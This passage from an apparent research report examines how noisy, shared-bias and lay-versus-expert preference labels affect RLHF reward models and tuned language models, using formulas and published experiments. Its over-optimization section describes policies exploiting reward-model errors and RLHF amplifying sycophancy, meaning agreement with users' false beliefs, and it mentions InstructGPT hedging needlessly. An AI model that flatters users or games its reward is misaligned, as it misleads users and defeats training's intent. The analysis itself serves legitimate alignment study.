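Circles can also appear in pooled labels when every individual rater is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies the Condorcet paradox from voting theory to preference data. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward model can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. The paper proves that a reward model can match the majority's preferences over a set of answers if and only if those preferences contain no circle.

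Developers do find circular preferences in their data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which documents a family of reward models and the preference data behind them, describes them as clusters of conflicting labels on similar prompts and answers. Its developers searched for these clusters and for near-ties to keep them from dominating training. Circular preferences in pooled data don't prove that raters were careless. They may come from one rater who changes criteria or from three raters with different tastes, and a developer has to know who gave each label to tell which.

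#### Are experts any steadier?

A search found no study in which lay raters and domain experts judged the same pairs twice, so that how often each group repeats its choices could be compared. The evidence on self-consistency comes from members of the public, and the evidence on experts measures their agreement with one another. The data can't show whether MultiPref's experts disagreed 50.1% of the time because they hold firm but different views, or because each would also disagree with their own label a week later.

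The closest evidence on whether experts rate more consistently than lay people is indirect. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, income, politics and education predicted a rater's inconsistency in PluriHarms. They found almost no relationship, and the effect of education was indistinguishable from zero. But general schooling differs from knowledge of the subject, and the measure has the faults already described. One could reasonably expect a pharmacist to be more consistent than a lay rater on whether a stated dose is safe, because the pharmacist can rely on the same fact each time, but not on whether the explanation is too long. A small experiment could test this by giving both groups a few dozen pairs twice, a week apart, and scoring questions of fact and style separately.

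## How labelling errors affect the tuned model

On MultiPref, unanimous crowdworkers and unanimous experts preferred opposite responses on about one pair in eleven. How much such reversals harm a model depends on how they are distributed. Random mistakes weaken the training signal, but a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. When many raters err in the same direction, the model learns something false, and more labels reinforce it. Most experiments cover only random mistakes, which are easy to simulate.

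### What random flips do to the signal

Suppose careful raters would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and each label is reversed with probability ε, the flip rate. A label then favours A if the rater prefers A and the label is not reversed, or if the rater prefers B and the label is reversed.

P(label for A) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the distance of each response's share from 50% by 1 − 2ε. If careful raters choose response A over response B 88% of the time, A gets 73% of the labels at a flip rate of 20% and 58% at 40%. A keeps its majority as long as ε is below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels are random, and above that most of them favour B.

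A reward model trained on enough of these labels still puts the answers in the right order, but it scores them too close together. With 20% of labels flipped, even a perfect answer paired with gibberish is preferred in only 80% of the labels, so the largest score difference the model can learn is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A true difference of 1 shrinks to 0.57, and a true difference of 3 shrinks to 1.22. Wang, Liu and colleagues confirmed this in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) by training a reward model on a single pair with a clear winner. Its predicted preference for the better answer settled near 80% with 20% of labels flipped and near 60% with 40% flipped.

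### How many more labels random errors cost

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked out how much extra data a weaker signal requires. They first changed the DPO loss so that random flips cancel on average. If L is the ordinary loss on a label and L′ is the loss on the same pair with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

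Subtracting a fraction of the swapped loss removes the average effect of the wrong labels, and dividing by 1 − 2ε restores the original scale. The researchers then proved that the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount proportional to

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d / n)

where n is the number of labels and d the number of parameters that training adjusts. To keep this limit fixed as ε rises, n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². Pollsters face the same arithmetic, since detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many respondents.

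| Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to clean labels | If 10,000 clean labels would do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 15,600 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 27,800 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 62,500 |
| 40% | 25 times | 250,000 |
| 45% | 100 times | 1,000,000 |

The proof assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, whatever the prompt or rater, and that the developer knows this probability. In practice, developers try several values and keep the one that works best. The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula before any flips, and that the policy is log-linear, which roughly means that training adjusts only the last layer of the language model. The starting model's answers must also be varied enough, because the labels give no information about kinds of answer that never appear in the pairs. The multipliers compare guarantees for the corrected method, so they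 are a rough guide to what ordinary DPO would need.

The multiplier also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. Anthropic's workers and researchers agreed on about 63% of comparisons. If the researchers were always right, the workers had a flip rate of 37%, and the developers needed about 15 times as many labels as they would have with clean ones. If the two groups were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each had a flip rate of about 25%, and the multiplier was only 3.8. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset are noisy, but acknowledges that preference data, unlike most labelled datasets, has no objective ground truth.

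Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found a lower figure on the same public data. They tried flip rates from 10% to 40% in their corrected loss, and 10% worked best. The two results are hard to reconcile if all the noise is random flips, but easier if much of the disagreement reflects taste or errors that the correction doesn't address.

In another experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tuned GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier as the true measure of success. They flipped each label in a training set of 10,000 pairs with a probability of 40%. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.93 out of 1 after 200 training steps, dropped to 0.72 at 400 and stood at 0.88 from 600 to 1,000. With clean labels it scored 0.99 throughout. The corrected loss matched that with the flipped labels, even though it had the same 10,000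 pairs rather than 25 times as many, probably because 10,000 pairs are far more than a model needs to learn to sound positive. A developer who has more labels than an easy task requires can tolerate error rates that would be ruinous on a hard one.

### When voting helps

Developers can also reduce errors before training by giving each pair to several raters and keeping the majority's choice. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. A majority of five is right 84% of the time.

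Majority voting is not always a good use of money. Three votes lower the flip rate from 30% to about 22%, which cuts the multiplier in the table from 6.3 to 3.1. But each pair takes three labels, so the developer pays for 9.3 labels where 6.3 single labels on different pairs would have given the same guarantee. With five votes, the figure rises to 11. When new prompts and answers cost little, the bound therefore implies that it is better to spread labels over more pairs. Voting is more useful when prompts are scarce, or in a test set, where each label needs to be right.

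Majority voting makes labels less accurate on items where a shared cue misleads most raters. Suppose one answer contains a confident falsehood that leaves each rater only a 40% chance of choosing correctly. A majority of three is then right 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%. The raters still judge separately, but the same falsehood draws each of them towards the same mistake. In the flip formula, ε is 0.6 and 1 − 2ε is negative, so the labels favour the worse answer, and collecting more of them makes that result more certain.

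Majority voting can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on items with a misleading cue. If such items make up 10% of a dataset and raters label 40% of them correctly, compared with 70% of the rest, single labels are 67% accurate overall. Taking the majority of five votes raises overall accuracy to 78% but lowers accuracy on the misleading items to 32%. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would miss this drop. Giving more weight to reliable raters helps with these items only if some raters resist the cue.

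### Experiments with flipped labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how tuning deteriorates as more preference labels are flipped. They tuned a model with 770 million parameters, very small by current standards, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. A larger model, with 11 billion parameters, scored the answers, and its scores determined the label they treated as correct for each pair. They then flipped a chosen share of the labels and tuned the smaller model with DPO. The larger model also judged how often the tuned model's answers beat those of the starting model.

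The researchers corrupted the labels by flipping each one with the same probability, by making flips more likely when the two answers had similar scores, or by adding a random number to each score before comparing the two.

The results followed a similar curve in all three cases. Below a flip rate of 30%, another ten percentage points of flips lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% the tuned policy still won more than half of its comparisons with the starting policy, but with completely random labels it won fewer than half, so tuning had made it worse. The flip-rate formula predicts this shape. Raising the flip rate from 0% to 10% multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.6, raising it from 30% to 40% multiplies that number by four, and at 50% no number of labels is enough.

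The three kinds of corruption did about equal harm, so Gao and colleagues infer that the rate of noise matters more than its type. This holds only for the types they tried, none of which is a bias that raters share. The random numbers were unrelated to an answer's length, tone or subject, so they could not push the policy in any consistent direction.

Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model generally did not help. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) weakened the penalty instead, but DPO with 40% of pairs swapped still performed well below DPO on unaltered labels. Gao and colleagues had more success discarding close pairs, which improved results for the two kinds of corruption that concentrate flips on close pairs, even when it removed over half the data. It did not help with uniform flips, because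 the remaining pairs were just as likely to have wrong labels. The filter also used the 11-billion-parameter model's scores to decide which pairs were close. A developer would not have these true scores, so a practical filter would probably do less well.

Wang, Liu and colleagues ran a newer version of the test on larger models and had GPT-5 judge the results. The percentages below are win rates against the starting model after ordinary DPO.

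| Model and task | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

The researchers added these flips to human labels that already contained errors. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random would bring the error rate to 45%, because some flips would correct existing mistakes (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.45). The labels in the last column may therefore be nearly as bad as the worst labels that still gave Gao and colleagues a benefit, and all four models still improved on their starting points.

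Using a reward model directly to choose answers was riskier. The researchers had the starting model write 20 answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick one, and compared the pick with the starting model's default answer. For Qwen3 on dialogue, the picks won 63.4% of comparisons with no added label flips but only 43.9% with 40% added, so users would have been better off without the reward model at that level. In the other three combinations of model and task, the picks still won at least 63% of the time.

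Wang, Liu and colleagues also propose a loss that gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned so far. With 40% added flips, it raised the Llama model's win rate on dialogue from 69.8% to 85.6%. It needs only a high enough estimate of the flip rate, whereas the correction by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues needs an accurate one. But if most raters share a misconception, an expert's correct label will contradict the model, and the loss will tend to give it little weight. The derivation also assumes that one answer in each pair is better for everyone, so it treats every difference in taste as noise.

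Average scores can also hide which comparisons are most affected. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a growing share of labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known answers. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 76% with half and 72% with three quarters. (A random two-way label is right half the time, so randomising three quarters of the labels flips only about 38% of them.) As the randomised share rose from a quarter to three quarters, accuracy fell from 93% to 87% on ordinary chat comparisons, but from 68% to 55%, close to guessing, on a harder set. Labelling errors may therefore harm the model most on subtle comparisons, which may also be where lay raters most need help.

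### Wrong answer keys in mathematics

Labelling errors also affect training with automatic checks, since the answer key may be wrong. Earlier studies had reported that models improved almost as much with incorrect keys as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the data behind this result and found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were correct but in an unexpected format.

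After removing these, they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 12,769 problems whose answer keys were all wrong. It scored 8% to 10% lower on standard tests than the same model trained on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. Training on wrong keys thus gave the model the benefit of learning the format but no further gain in mathematics. Learning the format was enough to beat the untrained model when each got one attempt per problem, but the untrained model solved more problems when each got several.

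The incorrect keys were mistakes that the same model had made earlier. It could easily reproduce them, so during training it earned rewards about two and a half times as high as on correct keys. When the keys were random numbers, the model could not learn to predict them, and its scores fell below those of the untrained model.

A 40% error rate in answer keys affects a model differently from a 40% flip rate in preference labels. Flipping half of all preference labels leaves nothing to learn, because each wrong label offsets a right one. When half of the answer keys are wrong, the errors are scattered over many different answers, so a model can still learn from the correct keys. In these experiments, making 10% of the keys wrong lowered accuracy by 1.5%, and the drop grew to nearly 10% when every key was wrong. Accuracy did not fall steeply near 50% wrong keys, but every level of error did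 some harm.

Zhu and Kang also studied real human mistakes, which few of these experiments include. In 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, they found that people had written the wrong query for 372. Models trained on the original queries scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower than models trained on the corrected ones. A method designed to compensate for random errors in the reward gave no consistent benefit. People's mistakes in these queries often stem from ambiguous wording, so they depend on the question rather than occurring at random.

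### Over-optimization and shared errors

Early in RLHF, the policy's answers resemble those that raters compared, so the ones that the reward model scores higher are usually better. As training continues, the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising, but quality levels off and can then decline, a problem called over-optimization of the reward model.

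Scattered errors in the scores mostly make this process less efficient. Suppose each score is the answer's quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Choosing the highest-scoring answers then raises quality, on average, by half as much as it raises the score. Quality falls only if tuning reinforces a feature that the reward model overrates and that makes answers worse. A bias shared by raters can cause the reward model to overrate such a feature.

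Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse one example, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They start from the exact solution to the penalised RLHF objective, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to

starting probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's score and β, as before, sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the starting model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers, and that agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than corrections. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that raters chose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. With β at 1, tuning raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 41%. With β at 0.25, which lets the policy move further, it rises to 76%. Fairly mild favouritism among raters has become a strong habit in the model.

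More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that tuning makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(r/β) among the starting model's answers. Because this quantity grows so fast with the score, a few very high-scoring answers that agree with false beliefs can make agreement more common under heavy optimization, even if agreeing answers score lower on average than corrections. This can't happen if the starting model never agrees with false beliefs, because there are no such answers to reinforce. Scattered labelling errors have no consistent link to agreement or any other behaviour, so with enough data they create no score gap for tuning to amplify.

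*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested what happens when a rater's mistakes follow a pattern. It used small language models in place of people, because a small model tends to fail on the same kinds of problem. The small model wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning of a larger one, and a classifier built on the same small model then supplied the preference labels for DPO.

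Supervised fine-tuning worked fairly well, in that the larger model outperformed the small one it had imitated. DPO on the small model's preference labels then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. When the researchers used perfect labels instead on mathematics problems, DPO improved the same starting model, so the flawed labels were a large part of the problem. With flawed labels, DPO helped only when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was strong. But a strong penalty also prevented the large changes needed to correct what the model had learned from bad examples.

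Gao and colleagues had found that a stronger penalty generally didn't help. The experiments differ in several ways, but one plausible reason for the different results is the type of error. Random flips give the policy no flaw in the labels to exploit, so a stronger penalty mainly slows its learning. When the errors follow a pattern, the policy can exploit them, and the penalty limits how far it does so.

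Ye and colleagues had more success when they used the comparisons to decide whether to replace an original example answer with one written by the model, and then repeated the supervised fine-tuning. This method also beat DPO in a trial where people wrote the examples and judged the answers under time limits. In both settings the examples were as unreliable as the preference labels. A developer who starts with good examples has fewer errors to correct, so a strong penalty is less of a problem.

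#### The length of training

Over-optimization can occur even when nobody adds errors to the labels. Yan and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, and tested it after 200 and 800 training steps. The starting model scored 33.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With standard RLHF, its score was unchanged after 200 steps and fell to 31.5% after 800.

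GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the drop amounts to about 23 questions and could partly be chance. It was also not typical, since scores on ten of the 16 benchmarks were above their starting level after 800 steps. A comparison within the same experiment provides better evidence. The reward model had five scoring heads, each trained on a different fifth of the data. Standard RLHF used the score from the most confident head. When the researchers blended this with the lowest score from any head, the model reached 36.4% on GSM8K after 800 steps. The preference labels were the same in both cases, but the blend gave lower scores to answers that only some of the heads rated highly.

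Careful labelling would not have removed the problem entirely. Yan and colleagues built a toy example with eight prompts, eight possible answers and an ideal rater who always preferred the right answer. The reward model still learned wrong scores, partly because the preference data covered only a few of the possible comparisons. A policy can therefore exploit gaps in the data as well as mistakes in the labels.

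Gaps in the data and biases shared by raters affect early-stage tuning less, provided runs are short and the policy's answers still resemble the ones raters saw. Collecting new labels on each version of the policy, as Meta did for Llama 2, helps in a similar way. New labels from the same raters can fill the gaps, but they will repeat the shared biases.

### What simulated errors leave out

Studies still usually simulate human error by flipping labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping a fixed share of pairs as a standard protocol for representing labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". But uniform flips model subjective labels poorly, because people with different tastes disagree about particular kinds of answer and agree about others.

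Real errors also depend on the prompt. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions shift a rater's judgement in ways that carry over to the tuned model. Not every consistent error is harmful. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a systematic shift in label calibration barely changed the reward model's accuracy. A rater who exaggerates every preference still ranks the answers correctly, but always preferring the more confident answer leads to wrong rankings.

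The measures of success also have limits. Gao and colleagues used the same model to define the correct labels and to judge the tuned policy, so any quality that model failed to capture was missing from both the labels and the evaluation. Wang, Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, and its preferences may overlap with the raters'. If both favour longer answers, a policy that has only learned to write longer answers will appear to have improved.

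None of these experiments trained one model on lay labels and another on expert labels for the same pairs, but the flip-rate formula gives a rough estimate of how many more lay labels a developer would need. If the 9.2% of unanimous MultiPref pairs on which crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners were random errors by the crowdworkers, the developer would need about 1.5 times as many lay labels as expert ones. Lay labels would then be better value if each cost less than two thirds as much as an expert label. Since 9.2% is probably a lower bound, the true multiplier may be higher.

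The calculation fails if the errors are concentrated in one type of prompt. Suppose that 5% of a dataset's prompts are medical, and that lay raters choose the worse answer on 60% of these and on 10% of everything else. The overall flip rate is 12.5%, so by the formula only 1.8 times as many labels are needed. A model tuned on this data could improve on nearly every general benchmark while its medical answers got worse, and more labels from the same raters would not correct those answers.

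## Where lay feedback has been enough

Developers have tuned models on labels from lay raters with good results, especially where any careful reader can check the answer. Most of these raters had no training in the prompts' subjects, but many had passed tests or received coaching, so the results are weaker evidence about lay raters who haven't been screened or coached.

### How many lay labels match one expert label

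Researchers studied the value of cheap labels well before anyone tuned language models on preferences. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid ten Mechanical Turk workers per item to repeat five language tasks that experts had already labelled. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

The often-quoted result that four lay labels match one expert label comes from only one of the study's five tasks. Workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers measured how closely each person's ratings correlated with the average of five experts' ratings. A single expert reached 0.58 on average and a single worker 0.43. It took the average of four workers' ratings to match one expert, but the number varied widely by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven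 and surprise nine, and for fear even ten workers fell slightly short. Part of the gain comes from averaging out individual quirks, so an average of four experts would presumably also have beaten one.

Groups of workers also did well on the tasks with right answers. When ten workers voted on whether one sentence follows from another, their majority matched the expert label 89.7% of the time. Experts in earlier studies agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such items. When workers chose which sense of the word "president" applied in 177 passages, the majority disagreed with the expert label on only one, and that expert label turned out to be wrong.

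Snow and colleagues also trained a simple emotion-scoring program on each kind of label. For five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one worker's score per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's scores. The researchers suggest that an expert's personal habits affected every label in the expert set, whereas several workers contributed to each lay set, so their habits partly cancelled out. Both programs performed poorly, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.12. The researchers had picked tasks they expected untrained people to manage, so the four-to-one ratio can't be assumed to hold for pharmacology or tax law.

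### From game clips to summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used lay comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one in which "better things happen". They were given a short description of each task and, for the games, were told to play for five minutes first. Each choice typically took three to five seconds.

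The robots learned from 700 comparisons per task and the game-playing agents from 5,500 per game. To measure the effect of human error, the researchers also trained on labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as these perfect labels and equally efficient, although one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight tasks. On the games, human labels often worked about as well as a set of perfect labels 40% smaller. If random errors were the only cause, this would mean that about 11% of the human labels were flipped, but the researchers also suspect that contractors were inconsistent with one another and worked at an uneven pace.

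In Enduro, a racing game, the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the program learned more from this than from the true score, which it seldom earned by chance. In Q*bert, the program trained on their feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow. The paper also describes a robot that learned to perform backflips from 900 comparisons, but the researchers labelled those themselves, so the result is not evidence about contractors.

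*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, with less success. When judging summaries, raters agreed with one another 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time. Later projects used two-way comparisons instead, so their agreement rates are not comparable with these. Raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the tuned model learned to copy, but the researchers thought the resulting summaries were fairly poor.

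Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to close that gap by preparing raters better. They recruited through Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid new raters to train on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, raters were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Before comparing two summaries, a rater read each without the original post and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers also held office hours, discussed some disagreements by video call, and dismissed the weakest performers.

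"Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On one subset, trained raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other (77% and 73% of the time). The task suited lay raters because the posts came from forums that a general reader can understand, about two thirds of them concerned relationships, and each post contained everything needed to judge its summary.

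In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred summaries from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the ones Reddit users had written. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the human summaries. Length accounted for some of the improvement. When the researchers controlled for length, the preference rate for a tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters fell by about five percentage points but was still about 65%.

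The researchers gained little from being more selective about labels. Excluding raters who agreed with them less often did not improve the reward model, and low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. Combining three raters' choices raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

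### General-purpose assistants

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers typed. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank answers to about 33,000 prompts. The screening test checked whether candidates could spot sensitive content and whether they ranked answers as the researchers did, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off, according to Coyne. The contractors were not a cross-section of the public. About 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree, three quarters were under 35, and just over half lived in Southeast Asia, according to Chalkidis.

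Screening doesn't seem to explain the contractors' consistency. A second group from the same vendors, hired without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who had produced InstructGPT's training data.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The preference labels account for only part of this result, because the model had also learned from example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Raters preferred it to a version trained on the examples alone in about 73% of comparisons, which is a better measure of what preference tuning added.

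The InstructGPT researchers generally told contractors to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. The model's success therefore shows that lay raters can label the prompts they feel able to judge. It is much weaker evidence that they can label prompts that need a specialist, and the instruction did not protect against plausible errors that contractors didn't realise they lacked the expertise to catch.

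Anthropic's researchers did less to steer their crowdworkers when they built a helpful and harmless assistant in 2022. They let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" mostly as they saw fit, and banned only a few for very poor work. Coyne quotes the researchers' hope that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value for money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Despite the 63% agreement between workers and researchers, their approach is reasonable if errors are scattered, but not if many workers share a habit such as overlooking broken links.

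Meta screened its raters much more heavily. Candidates for *Llama 2* first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They then answered 42 questions, mostly about sensitive topics and ranking answers, and had to match Meta's criteria on 80%. In a third test, they graded and ranked more answers and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. Finally, they wrote responses to at least six prompts. These tests select for literacy and agreement with Meta about what makes a good answer, but not for subject knowledge.

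None of these projects trained a second model on expert labels for the same pairs, so their results can't show how much better experts would have done. The reward models that Kaufmann and colleagues trained on MultiPref can't show this either, because the researchers picked one of the four labels for each pair at random, which mixed the crowdworkers' labels with the experts' (in that dataset, experts are people with a graduate degree in the relevant field). A direct test would be to train one reward model on MultiPref's crowdworker labels and another on its expert labels, with everything else unchanged.

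### What the labels taught

The clearest improvements were in qualities that a careful reader can check against the request or a supplied text. Compared with GPT-3, the InstructGPT models more often attempted the user's task, kept to explicit limits such as "two paragraphs", and wrote in a way that suited a customer assistant. They made up information in 21% of answers when the source material was in the prompt, as in summarising, compared with 41% for GPT-3. In the summarisation project, raters scored the tuned models' summaries higher for coherence, accuracy and especially coverage of the main points. They gave the top overall mark to 45% of the larger tuned model's summaries and 23% of the human-written ones.

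Some of this carried over to tasks that were rare in InstructGPT's training data, such as following instructions in French and answering questions about code. But the model often replied in English to prompts in other languages. Training on lay labels can also make a specialist answer sound better without making it correct. When the researchers asked what a list in a short program was for, the model gave a fluent explanation that wasn't quite right.

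Instructions can also introduce faults unrelated to the raters' knowledge. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that no one could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused such hedging by telling raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. A physicist following the same instructions might have trained the model to hedge in the same way.

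Lay raters should also be able to teach a model to refuse plainly harmful requests, since recognizing the harm in helping with a burglary takes no expertise. InstructGPT doesn't test this, because its developers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training and left refusals for later work, but Anthropic's crowdworkers did judge harmlessness. Requests whose danger only a specialist would notice are harder, as is the wording of refusals, about which MultiPref's raters often disagreed.

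### Why comparing can be easier than writing

Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks that people can judge but not perform. For example, most people can see which of two attempts by a simulated robot came closer to a backflip, though few could steer it through one joint by joint.

Comparing two answers is easier than writing one, because a rater needs to find only one difference that matters, while a writer has to get the facts, structure and wording right at once. Seeing the answers together often reveals that difference. If they give different dates for the same event, the rater knows that at least one is wrong and what to look up. Comparisons can also train a model to do better than the people who wrote its examples, as happened with the Reddit summaries.

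Comparisons are also easier than scores because they don't require raters to share a common scale. In an early version of the 2019 text project, raters gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10. Good raters often ranked answers similarly but used the scale differently, and marks drifted during training as raters got used to the model's new standard.

This advantage disappears when the rater can't see the relevant difference. Someone who doesn't know the tax rules would do little better than guess when comparing two memos that rely on different rules.

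### Are early rounds easier?

People who favour lay labels for early-stage tuning often argue that the answers still differ so much that anyone can tell the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula with a reliability number k for each rater can express this argument, where Δ is the true difference in quality between two answers:

accuracy = σ(kΔ)

Suppose, for illustration, that k is 2 for an expert and 1 for a lay rater. Nobody has measured these values. The last column shows how many lay labels would replace one expert label, estimated with the formula for random errors.

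| Quality gap Δ | Expert accuracy | Lay accuracy | Lay labels per expert label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 95% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 52% | 4.0 |

An expert's extra skill adds almost nothing when two responses differ widely in quality, but it saves a lot of labels when they are close, even though the expert is often wrong too. The difference in accuracy between expert and lay raters is largest at intermediate gaps in quality and shrinks again on the closest pairs, where both are nearly guessing. The formula applies only when a lay rater chooses correctly more than half the time, so it doesn't cover confident falsehoods that mislead most lay raters, however wide the gap in quality.

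The summarisation project supports part of this argument. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries by the same tuned model, and on about 80% of the easiest, between an untuned model's summary and a human-written one. If their errors were independent, each of them chose the better summary about 77% of the time on hard pairs and 89% on easy ones. After discussing the pairs, they agreed on about 95%, so much of their disagreement did not come from fixed differences in taste. Raters agreed with the researchers at similar rates, from 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Judging was evidently easier when the summaries differed more in quality, as Meta also found. These figures don't show whether larger differences in quality also narrowed the gap between lay raters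 and experts.

The MultiPref result from Jha seems to contradict this, since crowdworkers and experts disagreed about as often however far apart the two models were in quality. But two models can differ in average quality and still produce many pairs of answers that are close. If one model's answers are better by 0.5 on average, and the quality of each model's answers varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, the better model gives the better answer only about 64% of the time. The six models were also fairly similar, with only about 20 percentage points between the highest and lowest win rates, so even the most unequal models may have produced few pairs as lopsided as those in a first round of tuning.

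A better test would sort individual pairs by how much the two answers differ. MultiPref's raters marked each preference as clear or slight, so a researcher could sort the pairs by one expert's rating, then check how often the crowdworkers and the second expert agreed with that expert in each group. If the argument is right, the crowdworkers should agree nearly as often as the second expert on the clear pairs and fall behind on the slight ones.

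#### Crowd labels at the start of training

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, studied lay feedback from the first round to the last, but in simulated control tasks rather than text. They trained a two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty crowdworkers judged each pair of clips, and the majority's choice became the label. The study compared the crowd with a program that labelled pairs perfectly from the task's true score, not with experts. The table gives each figure's performance as a share of that achieved by training directly on the true score.

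| Task | Crowd, after first round | Program, after first round | Crowd, after last round | Program, after last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The crowd's labels were better than the program's at the start and worse at the end. The early lead was brief, since average performance up to the last round was about the same for both. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early lead to ties. At first the figure mostly flailed about, and the crowd often rated two clips equal, while the program always preferred one, however trivial the difference.

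This gives only limited support to using lay labels early. The crowdworkers agreed least in the first round, with a kappa of about 0.1, and most in the last, at 0.45. Early clips were hard to tell apart because nearly all of them were bad, whereas the quality-gap argument depends on early outputs differing clearly in quality. A language model that has already learned from examples gives some good answers and some bad ones. An early round is therefore useful for lay raters only if the answers they compare differ enough in quality.

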